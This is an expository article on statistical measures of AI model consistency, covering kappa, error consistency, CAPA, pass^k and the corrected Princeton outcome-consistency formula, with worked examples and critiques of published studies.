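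Ohmer and colleagues then split consistency by whether the English answer was right. Averaged over the versions, GPT-3.5 was always more consistent when its English answer was right. On PAWS, a yes-or-no test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the split can be calculated from the published accuracy and consistency scores, assuming every answer was a valid yes or no. English accuracy was 75.6%. The table gives chance levels in brackets.

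| Second version | Accuracy | Consistency | Upper bound | Right answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 67.6% | 76.5% | 92.0% | 79% (68%) | 68% (32%) |
| German | 64.3% | 74.7% | 88.7% | 76% (64%) | 71% (36%) |
| Italian | 75.1% | 82.2% | 99.5% | 88% (75%) | 65% (25%) |
| Dutch | 71.9% | 82.4% | 96.3% | 86% (72%) | 72% (28%) |
| Swedish | 55.9% | 67.9% | 80.3% | 66% (56%) | 75% (44%) |

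Swedish is an exception that doesn't show in the average. The model repeated its wrong answers more often than its right ones in Swedish, where accuracy dropped so much that many right English answers became wrong.

Ohmer and colleagues take the lower consistency of wrong answers as a sign that GPT-3.5 works out many answers separately in each language. A model that did this could reach the right answer in both languages, but it would rarely make the same mistake in both. But accuracy alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 75 out of 100 questions right in each of two languages, and 10 of its right answers become wrong in the second language. Since its accuracy stays the same, 10 wrong answers must become right. The model repeats 65 of its 75 right answers (87%) but at most 15 of its 25 wrong ones (60%). If a model is equally accurate on two versions of the same questions,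 gets more than half of them right, and is not perfectly consistent, it will be less consistent on its wrong answers, however it stores its knowledge.

The order reverses when the scores are compared with chance. GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong PAWS answers at least 30 points more often than chance in every version, and its right answers at most 14 points more often. This too happens mainly because right answers outnumber wrong ones. On a yes-or-no test, the two conditional scores can be calculated from the two accuracies and raw consistency, as they were for the table, so they add no information.

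Questions with more than two options do add information, because a wrong answer can also change into a different wrong answer. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023), an earlier study of GPT-3.5, included XNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the questions were translated from English to German, GPT-3.5 repeated 77% of its right answers and 66% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy in German was 60%, so by chance it would have repeated 60% of its right answers and, with errors split evenly between the two wrong options, 20% of its wrong ones. Even if the errors on each question always fell on the same wrong option, chance would account for repeating only 40% of the wrong answers. GPT-3.5 therefore carried many of its mistakes from one language to the other.

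The 2024 study has more direct evidence that some knowledge depends on language. Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about writers' birth years and companies' headquarters in five countries, and it generally did better when the language matched the country. For example, its accuracy on Dutch writers was almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across languages. This comparison does not rely on conditional scores, but it covers only two sets of questions.

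### Whether repeated mistakes are desirable

Ohmer and colleagues found fewer repeated mistakes than repeated right answers, but they regard each repeated mistake as stronger evidence of a shared representation. A model could learn separately from German and English texts that Rabat is the capital of Morocco. If it answers Marrakesh in both languages, it is more likely to be relying on a single false belief than making two independent errors.

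This argument is stronger when many wrong answers are plausible. An unusual error that appears in both languages is unlikely to be a coincidence. If a multiple-choice question has one tempting wrong option, choosing it in both languages is much weaker evidence, because different models often choose the same wrong option even though they share no representation. Ohmer and colleagues also note that texts in both languages could contain the same mistake.

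In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) argue that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong. A model that has learned a fact should put most of its probability on one answer, while a model that has not should spread its probability over many, so its answers should vary. This variation also gives a user who asks twice a chance to notice a mistake. Zheng and colleagues worry that larger models will produce incorrect but convincing information.

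Zheng and colleagues asked 26 models open-ended questions and marked each answer as correct, wrong or uninformative (for example, "I am not sure"). Another model then wrote wrong options that resembled the answer. They used these to build 20 multiple-choice versions of the question, each with the original answer, three of the wrong options and an "unsure" option. The consistency of an answer is the share of the 20 versions in which the original model chose it again. They averaged this share separately over correct and wrong answers. A model that picked at random among the five options would score 20% on both averages, regardless of its accuracy.

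Half of the 6,000 questions were about facts that should have been in the models' training data. The other half were unanswerable because they were about future events or invented people, so a model could avoid being wrong on them only by declining to answer.

Individual models were generally more consistent on their correct answers than on their wrong ones. Across models, the two consistency scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no example questions and 0.78 when it contained four. Both scores also rose with model size. The two kinds of consistency may still be separable, because when two of the four examples showed an "unsure" answer, the correlation fell to 0.51 and the models became less consistent on their wrong answers. Part of the original correlation may come from a general ability to handle multiple-choice questions, which small models often lack.

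Zheng and colleagues combine the two scores by multiplying the share of correct answers by the consistency of those answers, then subtracting the share of wrong answers multiplied by the consistency of the wrong ones. With two wordings per question, this is equivalent to p − r, the share of pairs with two right answers minus the share with a repeated mistake. A repeated mistake therefore lowers this score by as much as it raises raw consistency. S scores 30 − 20 = 10% and L scores 84 − 1 = 83%.

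The disagreement is mostly about purpose. A stable false belief can be good evidence that a model has a single representation of a fact and still be the worst kind of error for a user. Raw consistency serves neither purpose well because it mixes repeated mistakes with right answers. For someone studying representations, agreement when both answers are wrong is more informative, if the chance level accounts for tempting options. Someone relying on the answers needs to know r, the number of repeated mistakes, which is 20 per 100 questions for S and one per 100 for L.

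*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) examined 11,401 pairs of matching answers in two languages and found that 225 of them (2%) were wrong. Comparing the answers could not have revealed these errors. All 225 came from questions that were answered correctly in at least two other languages, so the count leaves out mistakes made in every language.

### Easy questions after hard ones

Conditional scores also work for variants of unequal difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a test of 732 pairs of problems in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In one easy problem, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the task is to find the number of bedrooms. In the harder version, each bedroom also has two windows, and the task is to find the number of windows. Anyone who can solve the harder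 problem should be able to solve the easy one.

Their consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem given that it solved the harder one. Because a model's output varies, Yang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem to estimate how often it was right. If e is the probability of solving the easy problem in a pair and h the probability of solving the harder one, the score is:

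sum of (e × h) over all pairs, divided by the sum of h over all pairs

This is a weighted average of the probabilities for the easy problems, with more weight on pairs whose harder version the model is more likely to solve. If e and h were unrelated across pairs, the score would equal accuracy on the easy problems, which Yang and colleagues use as a lower bound. Their upper bound assumes that the easy version is easier by the same amount in every pair. Both bounds are rules of thumb, because the strict mathematical bounds were too wide to be useful.

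On programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo scored 88.1%, between a lower bound of 85.5% and an upper bound of 93.0%. Llama 2 70B Chat scored 74.7%, between bounds of 34.5% and 83.8%. This puts GPT-4 Turbo 35% of the way from its lower bound to its upper bound, and Llama 2 82% of the way. Yang and colleagues call this position the relative consistency score. It is unrelated to the measure that Johnson and Marasović call relative consistency.

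The formula treats the answers to the two problems in a pair as independent, so a model can exceed the lower bound simply because it finds some pairs easier than others. A score near the upper bound shows that the model finds the same pairs easy in both versions, but not that solving the harder problem helped it solve the easier one.

### How a better model can score lower

Conditional scores have a selection problem because they count only the questions that a model got right, or only those it got wrong, so different models are scored on different questions. Suppose that half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and that a model's answers to two wordings of the same question are independent. A small model is right with probability 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones. A large model is right with probability 0.95 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones.

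| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50% | (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 72.5% |
| Both wordings right | (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 41% | (0.95² + 0.5²)/2 = 57.6% |
| Consistency given a right first answer | 41/50 = 82% | 57.6/72.5 = 79.5% |
| Share of right first answers on hard questions | 10% | 34% |

The large model is more accurate than the small one on every question, but it is less consistent when its first answer is right. The small model's right answers come almost entirely from easy questions, which it will probably answer correctly again. About a third of the large model's right answers come from hard questions, where its second answer has no better than an even chance of being right, and this lowers its average consistency.

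Comparing each model with its chance level does not solve this. The small model is 32 points above its accuracy of 50%, and the large model is only 7 points above its accuracy of 72.5%, which makes the large model look even worse. Yet neither model repeats its right answers more often than would be expected from the difficulty of the questions.

ConsisEval has the same weakness. In an appendix on leaked test questions, Yang and colleagues show that if a model becomes more likely to solve one of the harder problems, its consistency score falls on average. The pair gains weight in the formula, and the model's chance of solving the easy problem in a typical pair is below its current score. Their results include cases that fit this pattern, all from the Llama 2 Chat family:

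| Task and model size | Hard problems solved | Easy problems solved | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7 billion parameters | 10.2% | 14.9% | 63.1% |
| Programming, 13 billion parameters | 14.2% | 20.2% | 61.9% |
| Instructions, 13 billion parameters | 24.9% | 48.3% | 84.2% |
| Instructions, 70 billion parameters | 36.3% | 56.6% | 81.0% |

In both comparisons, the larger model solved more of both the easy and the hard problems but had a lower consistency score. Selection is a likely explanation, but only results for individual pairs could rule out that the larger models were also more erratic.

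### Comparing models on the same questions

The remedy is to compare the models on the same set of questions. One option is to use only the questions that both models answered correctly in the first wording. In the example with easy and hard questions, 94% of these would be easy. The small model would answer 86% of the second wordings correctly and the large model 93%, so the large model would score higher, as expected. However, this leaves out most of the hard questions that only the large model can answer, and adding a third model changes the set.

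Researchers can also group the questions by difficulty and compare the models within each group. The large model then leads by 95% to 90% on easy questions and by 50% to 10% on hard ones. To get a single score for each model, they can combine the groups using the same weights for both. With the small model's weights, 90% easy and 10% hard, the small model still scores 82% and the large model scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

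*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) grouped 200 questions in this way to test whether AI agents are more often correct when they take similar steps each time they attempt a task. On the 132 easy questions, three of the four models were 7 to 17 points more accurate when they behaved consistently. On the 36 hard questions the pattern reversed, and 52 of the 61 consistent cases were wrong. However, the study defined hard questions as those with an average success rate below 40%, so most answers to them were wrong by definition. About 70% of the 52 were genuine repeated mistakes.

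Grouping questions by difficulty can also understate the difference between right and wrong answers if difficulty is estimated from the answers under study. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* compared how similar a model's reasoning was in two languages when the shared answer was right and when it was wrong. Similarity was 0.293 higher for right answers. Matching questions by the number of languages with a correct answer reduced this gap to 0.073, which was no longer clearly different from zero. That number includes the two answers being compared, so matching on it removes part of the real difference along with the effect of difficulty. Estimating difficulty from models outside the comparison avoids this overlap.

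## Correcting agreement for chance

A conditional score uses only some of the answers, and two models can end up scored on different questions. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, uses all the answers. It takes the amount by which agreement exceeds the chance level and divides it by the largest amount by which it could:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the kappa coefficient in 1960 to measure agreement between two people who sort the same items into categories. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

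### Kappa for models S and L

The result depends on what counts as agreement. If only correctness matters, two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. S got both wordings right on 30 questions and both wrong on 50, so its observed agreement is 80%. With independent errors at 40% accuracy, chance agreement would be 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%. If the answers must match, S's observed agreement is its raw consistency of 50%, and its chance level is 28%, the value for four options.

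| | S, correctness | L, correctness | S, answers | L, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 80% | 88% | 50% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 82% | 28% | 81.3% |
| Excess over chance | 28 points | 6 points | 22 points | 3.7 points |
| Largest possible excess | 48 points | 18 points | 72 points | 18.7 points |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

S has a higher kappa than L on both answers and correctness, although L's raw consistency is 35 points higher. S's kappa is much lower on answers than on correctness because 30 of its pairs contain two different wrong answers, which count as agreement on correctness but not on answers.

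Which model has the higher kappa on answers depends on how the wrong answers are spread over the options. With the earlier 70-20-10 split of errors over the three wrong options, kappa drops to 0.23 for S and 0.19 for L. If all the errors on each question fall on the same option, kappa is −0.04 for S and 0.17 for L. Kappa on correctness needs no assumption about wrong options, but differences in difficulty between questions still raise it. If S always answered 25 questions correctly and had an independent 20% chance of answering each wording of the other 75 correctly, its kappa on correctness would be 0.50.

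### Error consistency between people and vision models

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared two systems by computing kappa on whether each system's answers were correct, and called this measure error consistency. Two equally accurate systems can fail on different images. If they use the same strategy, the same images should be hard for both, although shared errors alone do not prove a shared strategy.

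For two systems with accuracies a1 and a2, chance agreement is a1 × a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2). Geirhos and colleagues computed error consistency for ten people and a set of convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. Each sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others were "cue conflict" images, which combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

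The networks agreed with each other more than people did. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in depth and design, had the highest value, 0.793. On cue conflict images, pairs of people averaged 0.331, while the widely used network ResNet-50 scored 0.068 against people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

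Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, derive an identity that clarifies what error consistency measures. Give each system a 1 for every item it gets right and a 0 for every item it gets wrong. The covariance of the two systems' scores is the share of items that both get right minus the product of their accuracies. Agreement exceeds chance by exactly twice this covariance, so:

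kappa = 2 × covariance/(1 − chance agreement)

For the two wordings of S, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, and kappa is 0.28/0.48 = 0.58. For L, the covariance is 0.84 − 0.81 = 0.03, and kappa is 0.06/0.18 = 0.33. Kappa on correctness is therefore high when two systems, or two wordings, produce errors on the same items.

Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had also tried to identify, and used the share of people who were right on each image as the human score. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, who averaged 71.9%, but only four of those 34 reached 0.489, the average kappa between two people. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four. Accuracy and error consistency ranked 37% of all pairs of models in opposite orders.

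### How accuracy limits error consistency

In an appendix, Geirhos and colleagues write that "Kappa corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it." Systems with independent errors score about zero at any accuracy, but accuracy limits how far kappa can move from zero. As with raw consistency, agreement between systems with accuracies a1 and a2 cannot exceed 1 − |a1 − a2|, so kappa cannot reach 1 if the accuracies differ.

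This cap affects the cue conflict results. People chose the category of the shape 77.5% of the time on average, while ResNet-50 and CORnet-S did so 18% of the time. At those accuracies, chance agreement is 32% and observed agreement cannot exceed 40.5%, which caps kappa at about 0.12. The networks' scores of almost 0.07 are more than half that maximum. People's accuracies were similar to one another's, so the caps for pairs of people were much higher. Comparing 0.07 with the 0.331 between people therefore exaggerates how much the networks differed from people.

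The silhouette results have a similar problem. High accuracy limits the covariance, although Athreya and Malladi argue that accuracy fixes only the average of a model's scores and leaves the covariance free. A model that rarely fails has few failures to share with anyone. If people are right on 72% of the images, a model with an accuracy above about 89% cannot reach a kappa of 0.489. This limit may explain part of the shortfall for the most accurate models.

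*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how kappa behaves when a system makes no errors. If only one of two systems is perfect, they agree exactly when the other is right. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the other system's accuracy, so kappa is zero whatever that accuracy is. If both are perfect, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The same applies when one model answers two wordings of each question. A model that is right on 100% of questions in one wording and 99% in the other has a kappa of zero, despite an observed agreement of 99%.

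When accuracies are equal, kappa has a simple interpretation. Suppose the second system copies the first system's result on some items, right or wrong, and is independently right or wrong on the rest. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa equals the probability of copying. S behaves as if its second answer copied the correctness of its first 58% of the time. For unequal accuracies, the copying probability has to be multiplied by:

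2a1(1 − a1)/(a1 + a2 − 2 × a1 × a2)

Here a1 is the accuracy of the system being copied. The factor is 1 if a1 is 50%, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time when comparing models with people. This makes kappa easier to interpret but does not remove the cap, so a model with 95% accuracy still cannot score above 0.10.

Estimates of kappa are also noisy. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping: they repeatedly draw as many items as the original test had, with replacement, and recalculate kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 vision models with humans, humans were still more consistent with each other than with any model, but every model's interval overlapped those of its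 neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%.

S and L fall well short of that. With 100 questions per model, a standard large-sample formula gives intervals of roughly 0.42 to 0.75 for S's kappa on correctness and 0.04 to 0.62 for L's. These intervals overlap, so the evidence that S is more consistent than L is weak.

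Item difficulty matters too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted images by how much the distortion lowered people's accuracy. They measured error consistency and how often a model and a person chose the same category when both were wrong. Neither measure was very informative on clear images, where errors were rare. Whether convolutional networks or the newer vision transformers made more human-like errors depended on whether the distortion was mild or severe.

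### Shared errors between language models

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Suppose two models answer the same half of a four-option test correctly and always choose different wrong options on the other half. Their error consistency is 1, although they give the same answer to only half the questions.

Goel and colleagues developed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to distinguish these mistakes and to use the probabilities that a model assigns to the options. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, which is how often the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Chance agreement follows the earlier formula for questions with k options, but m1 and m2, the average probabilities that the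 two models assign to the correct option, replace the accuracies:

chance agreement = m1 × m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2)/(k − 1)

CAPA is kappa calculated from these two values.

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, its chosen option gets a probability of 1. CAPA then becomes kappa on answers, which is 0.31 for S, 0.20 for L, and 0.25 for the two models that never share a wrong answer. With only two options, CAPA becomes error consistency.

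Measuring agreement from the models' probabilities, rather than only from the options they choose, keeps a small difference from counting as complete disagreement. On a two-option question, one model might assign 49% and 51% to the options and another 51% and 49%. They choose different options, but their observed agreement is 0.50. If one model assigns 99% and 1% and the other 51% and 49%, they choose the same option, yet their observed agreement is only 0.51.

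However, CAPA mixes uncertainty with disagreement. A model that assigns 70% to the right option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question has an observed agreement with itself of 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Its chance agreement is also 0.52, so it scores zero against a copy of itself. When CAPA is used to compare a model's answers to two wordings of the same questions, it measures whether sampled answers would match more often than chance, and it can be low even if rewording leaves the probabilities unchanged.

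Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five accuracy bands and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores on both tests, which means their mistakes were more alike. Tempting wrong options cannot produce this trend unless errors become more concentrated as models improve. With the 70-20-10 split, for example, tempting options add 0.10 to the coefficient at 40% accuracy but only 0.01 at 90%.

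Similar mistakes are a problem when one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Controlling for the graded model's accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

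Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, and found the same trend. The rate averaged 60% on their four-option questions and 42% on their second set. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, it was about 13.5 points higher on the first set and 5 points higher on the second. Question difficulty may explain some of the trend, because accurate models fail together mainly on hard questions, which may have more tempting wrong options. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

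Agreement can be high even between models with no known connection. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Tieman and Markou consider only pairs with at least one wrong answer and calculate the share in which both answers are wrong and identical. They then correct this share for chance with the kappa formula. Across the two wordings, S repeats its mistake in 20 of 70 such pairs, or 29%, compared with 14% expected from an even spread. L does so in one of 16, or 6%, compared with 2% expected. The corrected scores are 0.17 for S and 0.05 for L.

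A low coefficient does not by itself mean few shared errors, because the number of shared errors also depends on how often each system is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. If two systems have error rates e1 and e2, and r is the correlation between their errors, the share of items that both get wrong is:

e1 × e2 + r × √(e1(1 − e1)) × √(e2(1 − e2))

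When the error rates are equal, r is the same as kappa on correctness. The formula gives the share of questions a model gets wrong in both wordings as 0.36 + 0.14 = 50% for S and 0.01 + 0.03 = 4% for L. Even with S's kappa of 0.58, L would get both wordings wrong on only about 6% of questions, so L has fewer shared errors mainly because it makes fewer errors overall.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern with 15 open-weight models that judged whether statements were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share of false statements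 that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Shared errors also limit the accuracy a group of models can reach by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### When one label dominates

Kappa can be close to zero when two raters agree on almost everything. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored models for analysing satellite and map data. On one attribute they agreed on 13 of 14 models, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens if one rater gives all 14 models the same score and the other gives one model a different score. Observed agreement and chance agreement are then both 13/14, so kappa is zero. The study also reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which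 the raters agreed on all 14 models, but for perfect agreement the formula gives 1, or an undefined result if every score is the same.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains why such results are unstable. When one label dominates, chance agreement approaches observed agreement, and small changes in either can change kappa greatly, even making it negative. When kappa is computed on correctness, the dominant label for an accurate model is "right". Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and makes one error in each wording. Kappa is 1 if both errors fall on the same question and −0.01 if they fall on different questions.

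Two common alternatives give higher scores in such cases. With two labels, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50%, so it depends only on observed agreement. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001, sets chance agreement at 2g(1 − g), where g is the share of items that a rater gives one of the labels, averaged across the two raters. AC1's chance level falls as one label becomes more common, whereas kappa's rises, so *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) incorrectly describes AC1's as independent of how often raters use each label.

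The choice reverses the order of S and L on correctness:

| Coefficient | Chance level for S | Score of S | Chance level for L | Score of L | Score of L if its errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 52% | 0.58 | 82% | 0.33 | 0 |
| PABAK | 50% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 48% | 0.62 | 18% | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The last column shows the drawback of the alternatives. At 90% accuracy, two sets of answers with independent errors agree 82% of the time, which gives an AC1 of 0.78. At 40% accuracy, the AC1 would be only 0.08. PABAK and AC1 therefore again give accurate models higher scores, which makes them poor choices for separating consistency from accuracy.

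AC1 and kappa can also move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four language models search company filings for numerical limits in debt agreements. Each model flagged about one filing in five when only the main document counted. Counting attached documents too raised that share by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points but changed disagreement between models by at most 0.3 points. If two models agree on 95% of filings and the share each flags rises from 20% to 23%, kappa rises from 0.84 to 0.86 while AC1 falls from 0.926 to 0.923.

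AC1 has advantages for other purposes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that AC1's chance level tends to be more stable when labels are unbalanced. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less between samples than several forms of kappa. But it also cites the statisticians Vach and Gerke, who warn that AC1 uses a different model of chance and cannot simply be substituted for kappa. A low kappa for a highly accurate model often means that there are too few errors to measure their consistency. Switching to a different coefficient only hides this problem, but asking more or harder questions helps.

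### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models to judge which of two responses is better, and check the judges against human verdicts or known answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges on three benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements in total. Kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge.

| Benchmark | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa | Raw agreement of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kappa of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
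|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human preferences) | 38.6 points | 84.9% | 0.511 |
| JudgeBench (objective correctness) | 23.7 points | 96.4% | 0.841 |
| RewardBench (chosen and rejected responses) | 10.2 points | 95.6% | 0.898 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench to chance agreement among three balanced labels (first response better, second response better, and tie). But balanced labels would give a chance level of only about one third, at which Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The reported kappa of 0.511 would require a chance level of 69%. The raw score excludes comparisons that people labelled as ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so part of the gap probably comes from scoring different items. Isolating the effect of the chance correction requires computing both scores on the same items.

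Norman and colleagues also found that some judges were highly repeatable but biased by the order of the responses. They showed each pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the response in the first position. An unbiased judge would score zero. Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192, the largest of all 21 judges, but a self-agreement of 0.992 over repeated runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125 and a self-agreement of 0.988. A judge that always picks the first response would have perfect self-agreement over repeated runs, even though its preference would reverse whenever the order changed.

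## Measuring consistency over repeated runs

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in steps, for example by searching the web, running code or changing a booking. Researchers often run an agent several times on the same task because it may succeed once and fail the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible sources of this variation: randomness in the model's output and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. Accuracy affects consistency across repeated runs, as it does across different wordings.

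### Success in every run

A common measure, pass^k, is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the same as all-correct consistency, except that it uses repeated runs instead of different wordings. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵ = 59%. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the others is equally accurate but has a pass^5 of 90%. An agent that always solves the same 59% of tasks and never solves the others has the same pass^5 as the first agent, even though it is less accurate and perfectly stable.

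Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a pass^5 of 52% for GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models on a set of routine office tasks. From that figure alone, the model's accuracy could range from 52%, if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the others, to about 88%, if it had the same chance of success on every task.

Success rates also normally drop a lot when an agent has to succeed in several runs instead of one. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites a finding from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, that agents with a 60% success rate in single runs may show only 25% consistency over multiple trials. If every task were equally hard, an agent with a 60% success rate would succeed in both of two runs 36% of the time, and in all of four runs 13% of the time.

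### The Princeton study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) set out to measure the stability of agents separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated customers. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the others had flaws such as wrong answer keys.

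Rabanser and colleagues had each agent attempt every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where possible. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do not offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their default settings. They caution that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximise accuracy.

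Their main measure for repeated runs is outcome consistency. If p is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded, then:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and it would score 0 if exactly half succeeded. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results page, describes the measure as whether an agent gives the same final response every time. But the formula uses only whether each run succeeded, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to a task scores 1. Error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between samples, would count that variation.

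### The error in the February version

The version of the study that appeared in February 2026 used a different formula for each task:

score = 1 − s²/(p(1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance of the runs, with each success counted as 1 and each failure as 0. The formula was meant to compare a task's variation with the most that its success rate allowed. But when runs can only succeed or fail, the success rate p determines the variation. The sample variance of K runs is always p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), so with five runs the ratio of s² to p(1 − p) is 5/4 = 1.25 whenever some runs succeed and others fail. The formula then gives −0.25, which the researchers' calculation replaced with zero.

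| Successes in five runs | February score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The February score, averaged over tasks, was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. An agent that succeeded once in five runs on a task therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times. The published results fit this. In March 2026, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench listed scores between 0.31 and 0.77 for 13 agents, and each score matches a whole number of tasks out of 26, from 8 to 20.

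Princeton attributes the error to the factor K/(K − 1). The corrected formula avoids this factor by using the population variance, p(1 − p), and also replaces the denominator with 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate. Without the new denominator, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every mixed result and the score would still be zero. With both changes, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

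Readers Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado spotted the mistake, according to the final paper. One of the paper's appendices still describes outcome consistency as "normalized by the maximum possible variance at a given accuracy level", but the corrected formula omits this normalization and so no longer adjusts for accuracy.

### Bias from only five runs

The corrected score is too high on average when there are few runs. A task on which the agent has an even chance of success should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly. Two or three successes score 0.04, one or four score 0.36, and five identical results, which happen by chance one time in 16, score 1. On average, the task scores 0.2 instead of 0.

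The formula produces this result because it effectively compares every run with every run, including itself. If each of the 5 × 5 = 25 ordered pairs counts as 1 when the outcomes match and −1 when they differ, the average is (2p − 1)². For a coin-flip task, the 20 pairs of different runs cancel out on average, but the five pairs of a run with itself always match, which adds 5/25 = 0.2. In general, if p instead stands for the agent's true chance of success, K runs inflate the score by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. For a coin-flip task, that is 0.5 with two runs and 0.1 with ten.

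The Princeton study defends the choice because the score is meant to describe the runs that took place, not estimate a larger population of runs. That is reasonable, and every agent in the study was meant to have the same number of runs. But with five runs, the choice shrinks the expected differences between agents by a fifth, and scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

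Excluding pairs that compare a run with itself removes the bias. The result is 1 − 4s², so the sample variance is the right choice, with 0.25 as the denominator. Tasks with two or three successes then score −0.2, and the bias returns unless researchers keep these negative values in the average. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the consistency of agents' outputs with U-statistics, which average over distinct observations and so avoid this bias.

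### The link between outcome consistency and accuracy

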